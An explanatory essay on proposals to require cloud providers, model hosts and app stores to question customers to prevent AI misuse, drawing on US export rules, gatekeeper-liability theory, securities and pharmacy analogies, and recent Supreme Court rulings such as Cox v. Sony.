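# Gatekeeper duties for AI misuse: requiring cloud providers, model hosts and app stores to question their customers

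## What gatekeepers and duties of inquiry are

In law, a gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent a wrong by withholding a service or approval the wrongdoer needs. Auditors, lawyers and banks are familiar examples. Some lawmakers and researchers now want to give the same role in AI to companies that rent out computing power, run AI models for others, store model files or distribute apps. Many of their proposals include a duty of inquiry, a legal duty to ask questions and check the answers before or while serving a customer.

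A cloud provider rents out computing power, including the chips on which developers train and run AI models. A two-month-old firm with no website might ask a provider for a thousand AI chips. The firm may be a start-up whose founders have not yet made a website, or it may be a front for a company that US law bars from buying those chips. The provider earns its fee either way, and it has to decide whether to ask why the firm wants the chips. Unless a rule penalizes the provider for not asking, the cheapest course is to accept the order without questions.

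The missing website is a red flag, meaning a fact that should make a reasonable intermediary suspicious and so requires further questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, lists eleven red flags for companies that sell AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They include a customer with "little to no presence online", a customer whose only address is a home, a customer that will not disclose where its parent company has its headquarters, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips. BIS also advises sellers to check when a new customer incorporated, because the US first restricted these chips in October 2022 and a company formed soon afterwards may exist to get around the restriction. This is guidance for companies that sell chips,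 not a rule for those that rent them out, but a missing website is about as suspicious in a rental customer.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are the most developed form of inquiry. They require a business to verify who its customers are and, in stricter versions, who owns them and what they intend. According to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), US law requires banks to identify their customers, assess each customer's risk, examine the risky ones more closely, verify beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. A beneficial owner is the person who actually owns or controls a company, even if its papers name someone else. A US Treasury rule they quote set the threshold at substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent.

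Know-your-customer (KYC) rules apply to every customer, while a red-flag duty applies only when something looks wrong. US export law relies on this lighter duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises exporters that they may rely on what a customer tells them "unless red flags oblige you to take verification steps". The same advice forbids them to "self-blind", or cut off information that would otherwise reach them. Without that prohibition, a red-flag duty would favour the firms that learned least about their customers.

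### What a duty to ask leaves out

A duty to monitor content would require the provider to inspect what its customers store or generate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to existing laws that oblige computing companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material. A duty of inquiry can be far less intrusive. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would use what it already knows from the customer's order (how many chip-hours, what type of cluster, how the chips connect) and would not inspect the customer's code or data. The distinction is slightly blurred because the provider would also monitor usage, though not content, for anything that does not fit the customer's stated purpose. For instance, a customer might say it only wants to run a finished model while its usage looks like the training of a new one.

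Reporting a customer to the state is separate from questioning or refusing one. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels under which gatekeepers would fulfil their duty by reporting any client conduct they suspected, and would not have to stop the deal. Under a duty of inquiry alone, a cloud provider that disliked a customer's answers could decline the order and tell no one. The customer could then try another provider, which is one reason to combine the two duties, as bank rules do. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as related to, but distinct from, the provider's work of keeping records, verifying customers and cutting them off.

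A duty to ask also does not imply a duty to compensate victims. A company that breaks the export rules faces civil or criminal enforcement by the government, but the people whom the chips helped to harm get nothing from it. Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm regardless of how careful it was. It is unsuitable here because a provider would have to pay even after asking every sensible question. Lawmakers can add damages as a penalty for failing to ask without changing the duty itself.

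### Who sells what to whom

Renting out a thousand chips is an early step in a long series of sales, and lawmakers could impose a duty of inquiry at almost any step.

| Company | What it sells | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | AI chips and the servers that hold them | Cloud providers; developers with their own data centers |
| Cloud provider | Time on those chips | Model developers, model hosts, app developers |
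| Model developer | Access to a trained model, or a licence to use its files | Model hosts, app developers, end users |
| Model host | Use of a model over an online connection, or storage and download of model files | App developers, end users |
| App developer | An app built around a model | End users |
| App store | A listing, delivery to phones and payment handling | App developers, and through them end users |

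The end user is at the bottom of the supply chain and only buys. Most misuse happens at this level, although a barred company that trains its own model may not deal with any business below the cloud provider.

What a supplier provides matters as much as who the supplier is, because some products can't be withdrawn once they are delivered. A cloud provider can shut off rented chips in the middle of a job, but a chip seller cannot recall a chip from abroad. Model files are like exported chips in this respect. They contain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Once someone has downloaded the files from a host, neither the host nor the developer can cut off access to them.

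Some companies have several of these roles at once. Google designs AI chips, rents them out, trains models and runs an app store. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at, or in partnership with, the largest cloud companies. They would extend the provider's duties to computing that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise an AI developer with its own data centers could avoid these duties by not counting itself as a customer.

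A seller can also use contracts to question its buyers and have them question their own customers. BIS suggests that a chip seller get a signed statement from any cloud provider it supplies, confirming that the provider is not giving companies headquartered in China access to the chips for training AI models. It also suggests that the buyer promise to pass the export rules on to its own customers. A US rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) includes a condition that the buyer run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Sellers sometimes go further voluntarily. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had required foreign cloud providers to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China. This is a blunt gatekeeping condition,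 because Nvidia cannot learn anything about a particular customer from a provider's revenue share.

### Misuse, and the trouble with punishing the misuser

Misuse here covers fraud, cyberattacks, sexual images of people who did not consent to them, work on biological and other weapons, and access by foreign entities that the law bars from the technology. Unlike the rest, barred access is unlawful because of who the customer is, whatever they do with it. As TechSpot explained in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad*, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule aimed at that gap, took effect on 19 November 2026. To justify the rule, BIS cited the possible consequences of such access, including more effective weapons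 of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation".

These kinds of misuse depend on different suppliers. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, so a barred developer has to go to a chip seller or a large cloud provider. An app that undresses people in photographs takes very little computing power, but it needs a model and usually an app store or a website. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss some dangerous uses. Specialised models that don't need much computing power already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and targeted cyberattacks, and Egan and Heim would leave those to other safeguards. A duty on cloud providers alone, with a high computing threshold, would therefore address barred access fairly well but hardly address image abuse.

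Punishing misusers directly would be simpler, but the police may not be able to find them. Fraudsters use false names and work across borders. Shell companies, which exist on paper and do little business, dissolve when they get into trouble, and Egan and Heim report that such companies have hampered the US Treasury's enforcement of its money-laundering rules. An individual who makes abusive images may have no money to pay damages. State-backed hackers have a government to protect them. Weapons could cause so much harm that no later penalty would be adequate.

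Even direct punishment can depend on intermediaries. BIS warns that it may add foreign companies that train dangerous models to its Entity List, whether or not they have broken US export rules. Listing works by requiring suppliers to get a licence before they sell to the company, so suppliers have to know who their customers are. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to penalties on private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Its account of when such penalties make sense remains the starting point for the theory.

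### The five parts of a duty of inquiry

Anyone who drafts a duty of inquiry must decide which party has to ask questions, what triggers the duty to ask, what the questions are, how the party must respond to a bad answer, and what penalty it faces for failing to comply.

The choice of who must ask questions comes first because it determines which customers are questioned at all. In 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI computing. The November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters, but not from app stores. This includes checking whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer.

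A trigger can be the arrival of any new customer, a red flag, or a quantity, and quantities can measure quite different things. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, gives the rule's threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of how much work a set of chips can do at once. The licence requirement applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies more than that to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates at a little under 16,000 units, so supplying a thousand of them to a firm with a Chinese parent would cross the threshold immediately. Egan and Heim would instead count the total operations a customer performs over time, and suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4,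 OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Outsiders usually estimate that amount at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a thousand H100s more than a year and a half at 40 percent of their rated speed, so the same customer might never reach it.

The questions a gatekeeper asks depend on what the law is trying to prevent. BIS recommends that sellers ask a chip buyer for its line of business, the address where the chips will go, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and whether it will use the chips, resell them or rent them out. It also recommends requesting a copy of the business licence from new customers. The parent's location matters because, under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a sale needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in an embargoed country, even when the buyer is elsewhere. For a duty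 aimed at fraud or image abuse, the parent's location would matter less and the customer's intended product would matter more.

If a customer gives bad answers or refuses to answer, the provider might have to ask again, refuse service, seek a licence, report the customer or suspend a service already running. Export law forbids a company to go ahead when it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The agency's guidance also refers to "reason to know", a standard that treats a party as knowing what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts before it. Egan and Heim would go further in one respect, since a customer whose funding is unclear might have to explain it or lose access.

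Without a penalty, the other four parts may have little effect. Egan and Heim describe the history of the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law that makes banks report large cash transactions. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. This is one episode, and it concerns a duty to report more than a duty to ask, but the timing strongly suggests that the penalty increased compliance.

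### Why securities law is the natural comparison

Lawmakers have decades of experience with duties of this kind in the market for shares. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs underwriters to bring them to market and auditors to sign its accounts, and investors need brokers to carry out their trades. *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* (Gerner-Beuerle, 2017) describes how these gatekeepers are meant to review what the company discloses and withhold their participation if it breaks the rules. US law has long penalised all three for failing to ask questions. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, warn brokers about shares in "a newly formed company, with little trading, operating, or earnings history", a description that also fits the firm that wants the chips. Gatekeepers have sometimes failed, and FINRA, the body through which US brokers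 regulate themselves, has reported investigations in which firms missed the warning signs of illegal share sales.

The incentives are similar too. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the ethics of gatekeeping, observes that intermediaries such as accountants and bankers exist mainly to provide services for a fee, not to detect misconduct. The same is true of cloud providers. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, adds that auditors are weakened because a client they refuse can go elsewhere. He contrasts them with large companies that police their own business partners, as Facebook does with app developers, and whose threat to stop dealing with a partner can be devastating. An app store with few rivals has the same kind of power as Facebook, but a cloud provider in a competitive market looks more like the auditor.

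Share sales also involve several gatekeepers at once. *Multiple Gatekeepers* studies how their duties interact and traces gaps in US securities law to the way they divide the work among themselves. In AI, six kinds of company stand between the chip and the end user, which leaves at least as much room for each to assume that another has questioned the customer. Gerner-Beuerle found that no commonly accepted outline of gatekeeper liability had yet emerged, so securities law does not offer a finished model to copy.

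The comparison with auditors is weakest on verification, because an auditor examines the accounts of business already done, while a cloud provider asks about a customer's plans. Egan and Heim concede that a stated plan can be hard to verify, especially when the provider sells "confidential" computing, which is designed so that the provider cannot see the customer's data.

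## When a third party can be made to prevent another's wrongdoing

A duty on gatekeepers costs something even when it works. Customers who have done nothing wrong must answer questions, and the gatekeeper must pay staff to ask them. Kraakman presented gatekeeper liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly, with the same problems of practicality and cost as any other method of enforcement. His article set four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In slightly simpler words, they are:

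1. There is serious misconduct that "practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. Private incentives for gatekeepers to step in are missing or inadequate.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else they can buy.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

### The four conditions at a pharmacy counter

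Cold medicine is a useful test of gatekeeper duties because most buyers want it only to treat a cold. Pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, is also an ingredient in home-made methamphetamine. Under the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, in force in the United States since 2006, a shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's photo ID, record the sale and limit each buyer to 3.6 grams a day. A shop that breaks these rules can be fined and may lose the right to sell the medicine.

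The direct penalty for making methamphetamine was already a long prison sentence before the Act, but prison only deters people who expect the police to catch them. Fines have the same weakness. Suppose an offender gains $10,000 from an offence and the police catch one offender in fifty. The fine would have to exceed $500,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain, and hardly anyone who cooks drugs at home could pay that. The word "practicable" matters in Kraakman's condition because lawmakers can set a penalty of any size but can't collect it from someone who has no money or whom nobody can find.

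Shops had some private incentive to keep cold medicine from drug cooks, but it was too weak. They earned the same margin on a sale to a cook as on a sale to someone with a cold. Concern for their public image led some sellers to act, and Target and Walmart put the medicine behind the counter in 2005, before federal law required it. But cooks could still go to a shop that had not done the same.

Controls on cold medicine are the least reliable. A shop can refuse a buyer who asks for too much, but the buyer can stay under the limit at each of several shops. Methamphetamine cooks recruited groups of people to do this, which became known as "smurfing". Many states responded with a shared electronic log that alerts the clerk to stop a sale if the buyer has already reached the limit elsewhere. The log does not help when every recruit stays under the limit, or when some of them carry false papers.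 American shops also could not stop large producers in Mexico, who make the drug from other chemicals and now supply most of the US market.

Detecting suspicious pseudoephedrine purchases takes little effort, mainly because the clerk does not have to work out what the buyer intends. Checking an ID and recording the sale takes a minute or two. The 3.6-gram limit blocks bulk purchases but still allows more than two weeks' supply at the full adult dose. Asking each buyer about their plans would take longer and reveal less, because someone making methamphetamine would claim to have a cold.

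Kraakman also considered the burden that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties. At the pharmacy, these are sick people who have no photo ID or who arrive after the counter has closed. That burden is fairly light, but the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani has argued that heavier ones can push lawful customers out of a market.

Whether the Act succeeded depends on which wrong it was supposed to prevent. Small American drug labs, which can explode and poison the people who live near them, eventually became much rarer, but methamphetamine did not. Similarly, a duty on cloud providers might keep barred companies off American-owned chips but do much less to keep them from training models, if they could get enough computing power from suppliers the rule doesn't cover.

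Sometimes there is no gatekeeper left to make responsible. Zittrain describes how courts could hold a file-sharing company liable when it ran a central website or service, but newer peer-to-peer programs worked without one, so there was nobody to sue or shut down. Downloaded model weights raise a similar difficulty.

### Bouncers and chaperones

The pharmacy clerk is a bouncer in Kraakman's terminology. As Zittrain summarizes it, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who appear to be "bad" on some simple measure, such as age, identity or the quantity they want. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with a client, and uses it to watch and influence what the client does. A company's outside lawyer, for example, may work with the company for years, learn how its business runs, read drafts of what it plans to tell investors and insist on corrections before they go out.

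Bouncers are cheap and can treat large numbers of customers alike, but false papers or a borrowed name may fool them, and they don't learn what customers do once admitted. Chaperones can notice that a client's conduct has changed, but they are expensive and stand to lose income if they object too often. Bouncers therefore make more sense for a business with thousands of small customers, and chaperones for one with a few large customers. A cloud provider has both kinds of customer, so it could check the identity of everyone who opens an account and keep a much closer watch on the handful who rent thousands of chips for months.

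Kraakman's scheme also includes the whistleblower, who alerts the authorities after detecting possible misconduct. Because a whistleblower doesn't need power over the customer, the role is easier to assign than the other two, but somebody else has to act on the report.

Lawmakers and judges can give a business the wrong role. Zittrain discusses two American defamation cases against online services. In 1991, a court treated CompuServe as the distributor of a newsletter that someone had uploaded. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that what it carries is defamatory, and CompuServe won. In 1995, another court considered a message about an investment bank on Prodigy, which had presented itself as a family service and removed objectionable messages. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had undertaken to edit, and held it to a stricter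 standard. The court accepted that Prodigy might respond by editing less, and thought the choice would depend on whether customers would pay enough for screening to cover the cost of insuring against what the screeners missed.

Zittrain observes that the distinction seems at first to fit Kraakman's theory, because a company that already edits closely can act as a gatekeeper at little extra cost. But it also rewarded companies that monitored less, and Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year. Zittrain doubts that online services should have been gatekeepers for defamation at all. Lawyers and accountants know their clients' affairs and the rules that apply to them, whereas a bulletin board operator would have had to judge the truth of messages on every subject its users discussed.

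A lighter arrangement was available, in which the operator removed a message after the injured person complained. This moved the operator closer to a bouncer's role, since the victim did the detecting. It might also work for sexual images made without consent, at least where the victims find out about them. It would not work for a barred company training a model, because there is no particular victim to complain, or for a biological weapon, because a complaint after the attack would be too late. Somebody has to check for those kinds of misuse beforehand. The Prodigy case shows why a duty to check needs something like the ban on self-blinding in US export guidance.

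### Reputation as an alternative to law

Kraakman's condition about private incentives leaves room for the rival view that gatekeepers who care about their reputations need no legal duty. Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on auditors, analysts and lawyers. The legal scholar John Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, calls them "reputational intermediaries" because they pledge reputations built with many clients to vouch for what one client says. An auditor with hundreds of clients would seem foolish to approve false accounts for one of them, because it would gain only that client's fees and risk the trust that makes its signature worth paying for.

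The collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts and overstated its profits, badly damaged this theory. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, so according to the theory it should have been willing to lose the client to protect its reputation. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a criminal indictment and the loss of many clients. It had as much to lose as the theory supposes, yet it still approved the accounts. One likely reason is that all the partners share a firm's reputation, while the fees from a big client matter most to the few who handle the account, so those few may approve accounts that the firm should reject.

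Coffee thought Enron too peculiar to be evidence of a wider failure, so he looked at the 1990s as a whole. He found that gatekeepers' expected liability for going along with managers' misbehaviour had fallen while the expected benefits had risen. Over the same period, more companies managed their earnings or had to restate them. *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's 2006 book, reports that hundreds of companies restated their accounts and that the SEC sued scores of them and their executives.

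Coffee (2004), in *What Caused Enron?*, objected to the popular explanation at the time, that businesspeople had become greedier, because inferring worse morals from more scandals assumes what needs to be proved. His own explanation is better because it identifies changes in incentives that came before the scandals. But it can't isolate the effect of liability, because executives' pay also came to depend more on share prices during the 1990s, which gave them stronger reasons to press their auditors. The period does show that reputation alone was too weak to restrain gatekeepers once the rewards for giving in grew.

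*Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about another group of professionals, the outside experts hired to improve companies' compliance with the law. It finds that they achieve less than people expect, and suggests that this may be "a feature rather than a bug". Public enforcers often treat a wrongdoer more leniently if it relied on outside experts, so a company can benefit from hiring one even if the expert finds nothing. The article would allow this leniency only where the expert faced a meaningful threat of liability, or at least had to be transparent about the work. It also criticizes *in pari delicto*, a doctrine under which courts refuse to let one wrongdoer sue another over a wrong they share, because it blocks companies' claims against negligent gatekeepers. AI rules could create the same problem if they let a cloud provider satisfy its duty by buying identity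 checks from an outside firm that nobody could hold responsible.

Reputation is an even weaker restraint in most of the AI supply chain than it was in auditing. Companies pay for an auditor's honest opinion largely because investors want it. A cloud provider does not vouch for its customers. A hospital that rents computing power has little reason to care whether the same provider also rents chips to a front company, unless the arrangement becomes a scandal. App stores are closer to auditors, since people may choose a store partly because they believe someone has checked the apps.

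*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* lists as a known flaw that gatekeepers may try harder to escape legal liability than to prevent wrongdoing. A provider could, for example, collect a signed form from every customer and never read it. Liability also changes a gatekeeper's behaviour only if the gatekeeper can't pass the loss to an insurer or a client.

### Large companies as conscripted enforcers

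In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo contrasts auditors with large companies he calls "enforcer-firms", which regulators require to police other businesses. An enforcer-firm is usually a client of those businesses, or a partner they can't do without, so its threat to leave carries more weight than an auditor's.

Both models have been applied to Facebook. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was refusing to sign a report, and Facebook could have responded by hiring another auditor. The FTC also expected Facebook to supervise the developers whose apps used its data. That duty became prominent in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had gained access to millions of users' accounts.

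Van Loo finds similar arrangements in other industries. Environmental regulators and the US Justice Department required BP to audit companies that operate offshore oil platforms. The drug regulator expects Pfizer to make sure its suppliers and outside laboratories follow health and safety rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered American Express to watch independent debt collectors and call centers for deception.

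These duties operate mainly through contracts. The large company writes the regulator's requirements into its agreements with other businesses and reserves the right to inspect them. When it finds a violation, it must pressure or punish the business responsible, and the most severe penalty it can impose is to stop dealing with that business. The regulator then watches the large company instead of each of the smaller ones. In effect, the company gains powers to make rules, inspect and punish that usually belong to a public agency.

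Enlisting companies as enforcers appeals to regulators because large companies can have more compliance staff than the agencies do. Kristin Hickman reviewed Van Loo's article in 2020 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and repeats two of its comparisons: Goldman Sachs employed twice as many compliance staff as the CFPB, and Facebook's compliance reviewers far outnumbered everyone who worked at the FTC. But a large staff can still follow procedures without preventing wrongdoing, and Hickman notes that there is little evidence on whether, or in what circumstances, enforcer-firms are effective. She also reports Van Loo's concern that companies will avoid the duty by buying their contractors or doing the work themselves.

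Van Loo warns mainly that badly designed duties would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Agencies often impose duties through guidance or settlements, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation, and judges are unlikely to overturn them. The enforcer-firm's decisions are even harder to challenge. A public agency that revokes a licence usually has to give reasons and defend them on appeal, whereas a company that closes a customer's account may only have to point to a clause in the contract, although the customer's loss can be just as great.

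Kraakman's conditions don't directly address this problem, since they treat a refused customer as either a wrongdoer or a cost. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticizes the traditional theory because it focuses on the misconduct of the people whom gatekeepers control and gives little attention to their rights. She would make a gatekeeper's responsibilities depend on its control over participation in public debate, so that a man who blogs about his family would not have the same duties as the BBC. Her argument applies more strongly to an app store or a widely used chatbot than to a company that rents out chips, but a mistaken refusal can ruin a start-up in either case.

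Van Loo thinks the enforcer-firm is too new and too little studied for definite conclusions, but sees some ways it might be more accountable than an auditor. Many of these companies sell directly to the public and may respond to public concern. They are also already regulated, which makes them easier for an agency to supervise than a new class of businesses. Both points apply to the largest app stores, but the first is weaker for cloud providers, whose important customers are mostly other businesses.

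A small cloud provider with many competitors may also lose a sale by asking a customer too many questions. Rules that bind all the competitors would help, as the shared log helped pharmacies. The number of gatekeepers also matters. According to *Multiple Gatekeepers*, scholars had generally written as if one gatekeeper acted on each transaction, even though several usually do. An AI product may pass through a cloud provider, a model host and an app store, and a check too weak on its own might be adequate when combined with the others.

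### A checklist for AI intermediaries

These questions apply Kraakman's conditions, and the later objections to them, to a cloud provider, model host or app store:

1. Can the authorities find the misuser in time and impose a penalty that would deter?
2. Does the company already lose enough from misuse to make it look for the misusers without a legal duty?
3. If the company refuses, can the customer go to a competitor, split the order, use a false name or manage without the service?
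4. Can the company cut off the service after it has started, or is refusal at the outset its only chance?
5. Would a simple check at the door reveal the misuse, or would the company have to watch the customer over time?
6. What would the questions cost the company and its lawful customers?
7. Would the company lose more by failing to ask than it earns from the sale?
8. Can a customer whom the company wrongly refuses learn the reason and challenge it?

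## What the law already asks of intermediaries whose customers misuse a service

American lawmakers have written rules for particular trades, including banks, pharmacies and exporters, that require businesses to question their customers. Exporters, for example, answer for what they had "reason to know". Where no such rule applies, a victim who wants to hold an intermediary responsible has to rely on general doctrines about when one party is liable for another's wrong. Most of these doctrines require proof that the intermediary meant to help, which is hard to establish against a company that never asked its customers anything.

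### Cox v. Sony

The most important recent ruling concerned music piracy. Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers, and its contracts forbid them to share copyrighted files. According to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*, a firm that tracked piracy for the record labels sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices in roughly two years. Cox cut off just 32 subscribers for infringement in that time. It also issued warnings and suspensions under a graduated system that ended in termination, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

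Sony and other labels sued the internet provider Cox in 2018 over its customers' copyright infringement, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of some 10,000 works. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the two theories the jury accepted. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement that it had the right and ability to supervise. Under the test that lower courts then used, it was contributorily liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. The appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee, so it earned nothing extra from piracy. The court upheld contributory liability, reasoning that a company is culpable if it keeps supplying a customer who it knows will infringe. It also ordered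 a new decision on damages.

The Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for himself and six others, held that contributory infringement requires intent. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe and keeps serving them.

A copyright owner can now prove intent in only two ways. One is to show inducement, meaning the company actively encouraged infringement. Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost on this ground in 2005 after marketing its software to users of Napster, an earlier service known for music piracy. The other is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial lawful use. This test comes from a 1984 case in which Sony escaped liability for its Betamax video recorder because people could lawfully record a television program and watch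 it later.

Internet access has lawful uses, and so do rented chips and general-purpose AI models. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that a generative AI company should not be liable merely because it knows that some users infringe. The company would have to encourage infringement or design its system mainly for that purpose. This is a large change, because the appeals courts had applied the knowledge test for more than 50 years (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). Under that test, 163,148 notices were powerful evidence against Cox, but they now count for little because they prove only knowledge.

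Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed in a separate opinion that Cox was not liable. She saw no reason to limit copyright owners to two ways to hold a provider liable when the common law also recognizes aiding and abetting, although she thought Cox lacked the intent that aiding and abetting requires. Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes an example from her opinion. Under the majority's rule, an internet provider faces no liability for selling a connection to a company that it knows runs a website "that exclusively hosts illegally obtained copyrighted material". This example is closer to a cloud provider's business than the facts of Cox are, because cloud providers sell to companies that run their own services.

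She also warned that the ruling would weaken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Since 1998, that law has offered online services a safe harbour if they meet conditions that include having a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Cox had lost this protection because its policy was inadequate. The majority answered that a safe harbour is only a defence and cannot create liability. But a company that faces almost no liability has little reason to meet the conditions for a defence. Sterne Kessler still advises providers to keep their repeat-infringer policies, so her prediction may prove too pessimistic, at least for companies that follow cautious legal advice.

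### Twitter v. Taamneh

The Court had already taken a similar approach in a terrorism case. In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

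In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities but unanimously rejected the claim, according to the Court's official summary on Justia. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a particular wrong, and the family had not connected the platforms to the nightclub attack. A plaintiff with weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other. The companies had dealt with ISIS much as they dealt with everyone else, and the Court called their failure to remove it "passive nonfeasance". The Court feared that a different rule would make communications providers liable for any wrongdoing they knew about and didn't stop.

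A cloud provider might have a weaker defence than Twitter had. Its engineers may spend weeks helping a large customer set up a cluster of chips, a much closer relationship than the arm's-length one the Court described. If they knew the customer was preparing a particular attack, a court could find their help knowing and substantial. But victims would struggle to prove knowledge if nobody had asked what the cluster was for.

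### Rulings since Cox

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two early decisions that suggest Cox has left some room for claims against technology companies. Both came early in the litigation, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated copies of their books. Nvidia replied that the scripts were part of a general toolkit for building AI models, and that the toolkit had many lawful uses. In May 2026 the court let the claim continue because the authors had challenged only the scripts, which plausibly had no lawful use. On that reasoning, a model host with thousands of lawful models might still be liable for one tool it built solely for infringement.

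The other case, *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, involved a photographer who had sent more than 100 notices about specific images and alleged that Twitter did nothing. The court distinguished Twitter from Cox on the ground that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The decision is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's view that knowledge and inaction are not enough for liability. It may make more sense as a decision about what each company could do, since Twitter could remove a particular photograph, whereas Cox stored no files and could only cut off a subscriber's connection.

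*Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court has since applied similar principles outside copyright, in the patent case *Hikma v. Amarin*. The paper mainly covers trademark law, where some courts have come close to imposing a duty of inquiry. Since 1982, a supplier has been liable if it continues to serve someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Courts disagree about what this requires. When Tiffany sued eBay, an appeals court held that the platform could be liable only if it knew about specific infringing listings. Other courts have held flea markets and landlords liable when they knew counterfeiting was widespread and did nothing.

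One of those landlords ran a mall with 130 booths. Luxottica, which makes sunglasses, had warned it that some subtenants might be selling fakes, but had not named them. In 2019 an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably have expected the landlord to inspect the booths. This amounts to a red-flag duty, and a sensible one, since the landlord had been warned and an inspection would have taken little effort.

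Bernstein and colleagues think *Cox* puts such rulings in doubt, because the Supreme Court has said that contributory liability should be harder to prove for trademarks than for copyright. In *Pepaj v. Barcode*, decided in July 2026, a federal court dismissed a trademark claim against a landlord. The court remarked that the plaintiffs had not come close to meeting the *Cox* standard, but it expressly left open whether they had to meet it.

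### The reward for not asking

Where knowledge creates liability, a cloud provider takes a risk by asking a new customer how it plans to use a thousand chips. If the answer is worrying, the provider must either give up the sale or go ahead with a record of what it knew. A competitor that never asked has neither problem. Where knowledge does not create liability, as in copyright after Cox, the provider can ask safely but has little legal reason to, because it would be paying staff to collect answers that it may lawfully ignore.

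The doctrine of wilful blindness covers only the worst evasions. Under the definition Ochoa takes from a 2011 patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The doctrine would probably cover a provider that suspected a customer and told its staff to delete complaints unread, but not one that had never thought of writing a customer questionnaire.

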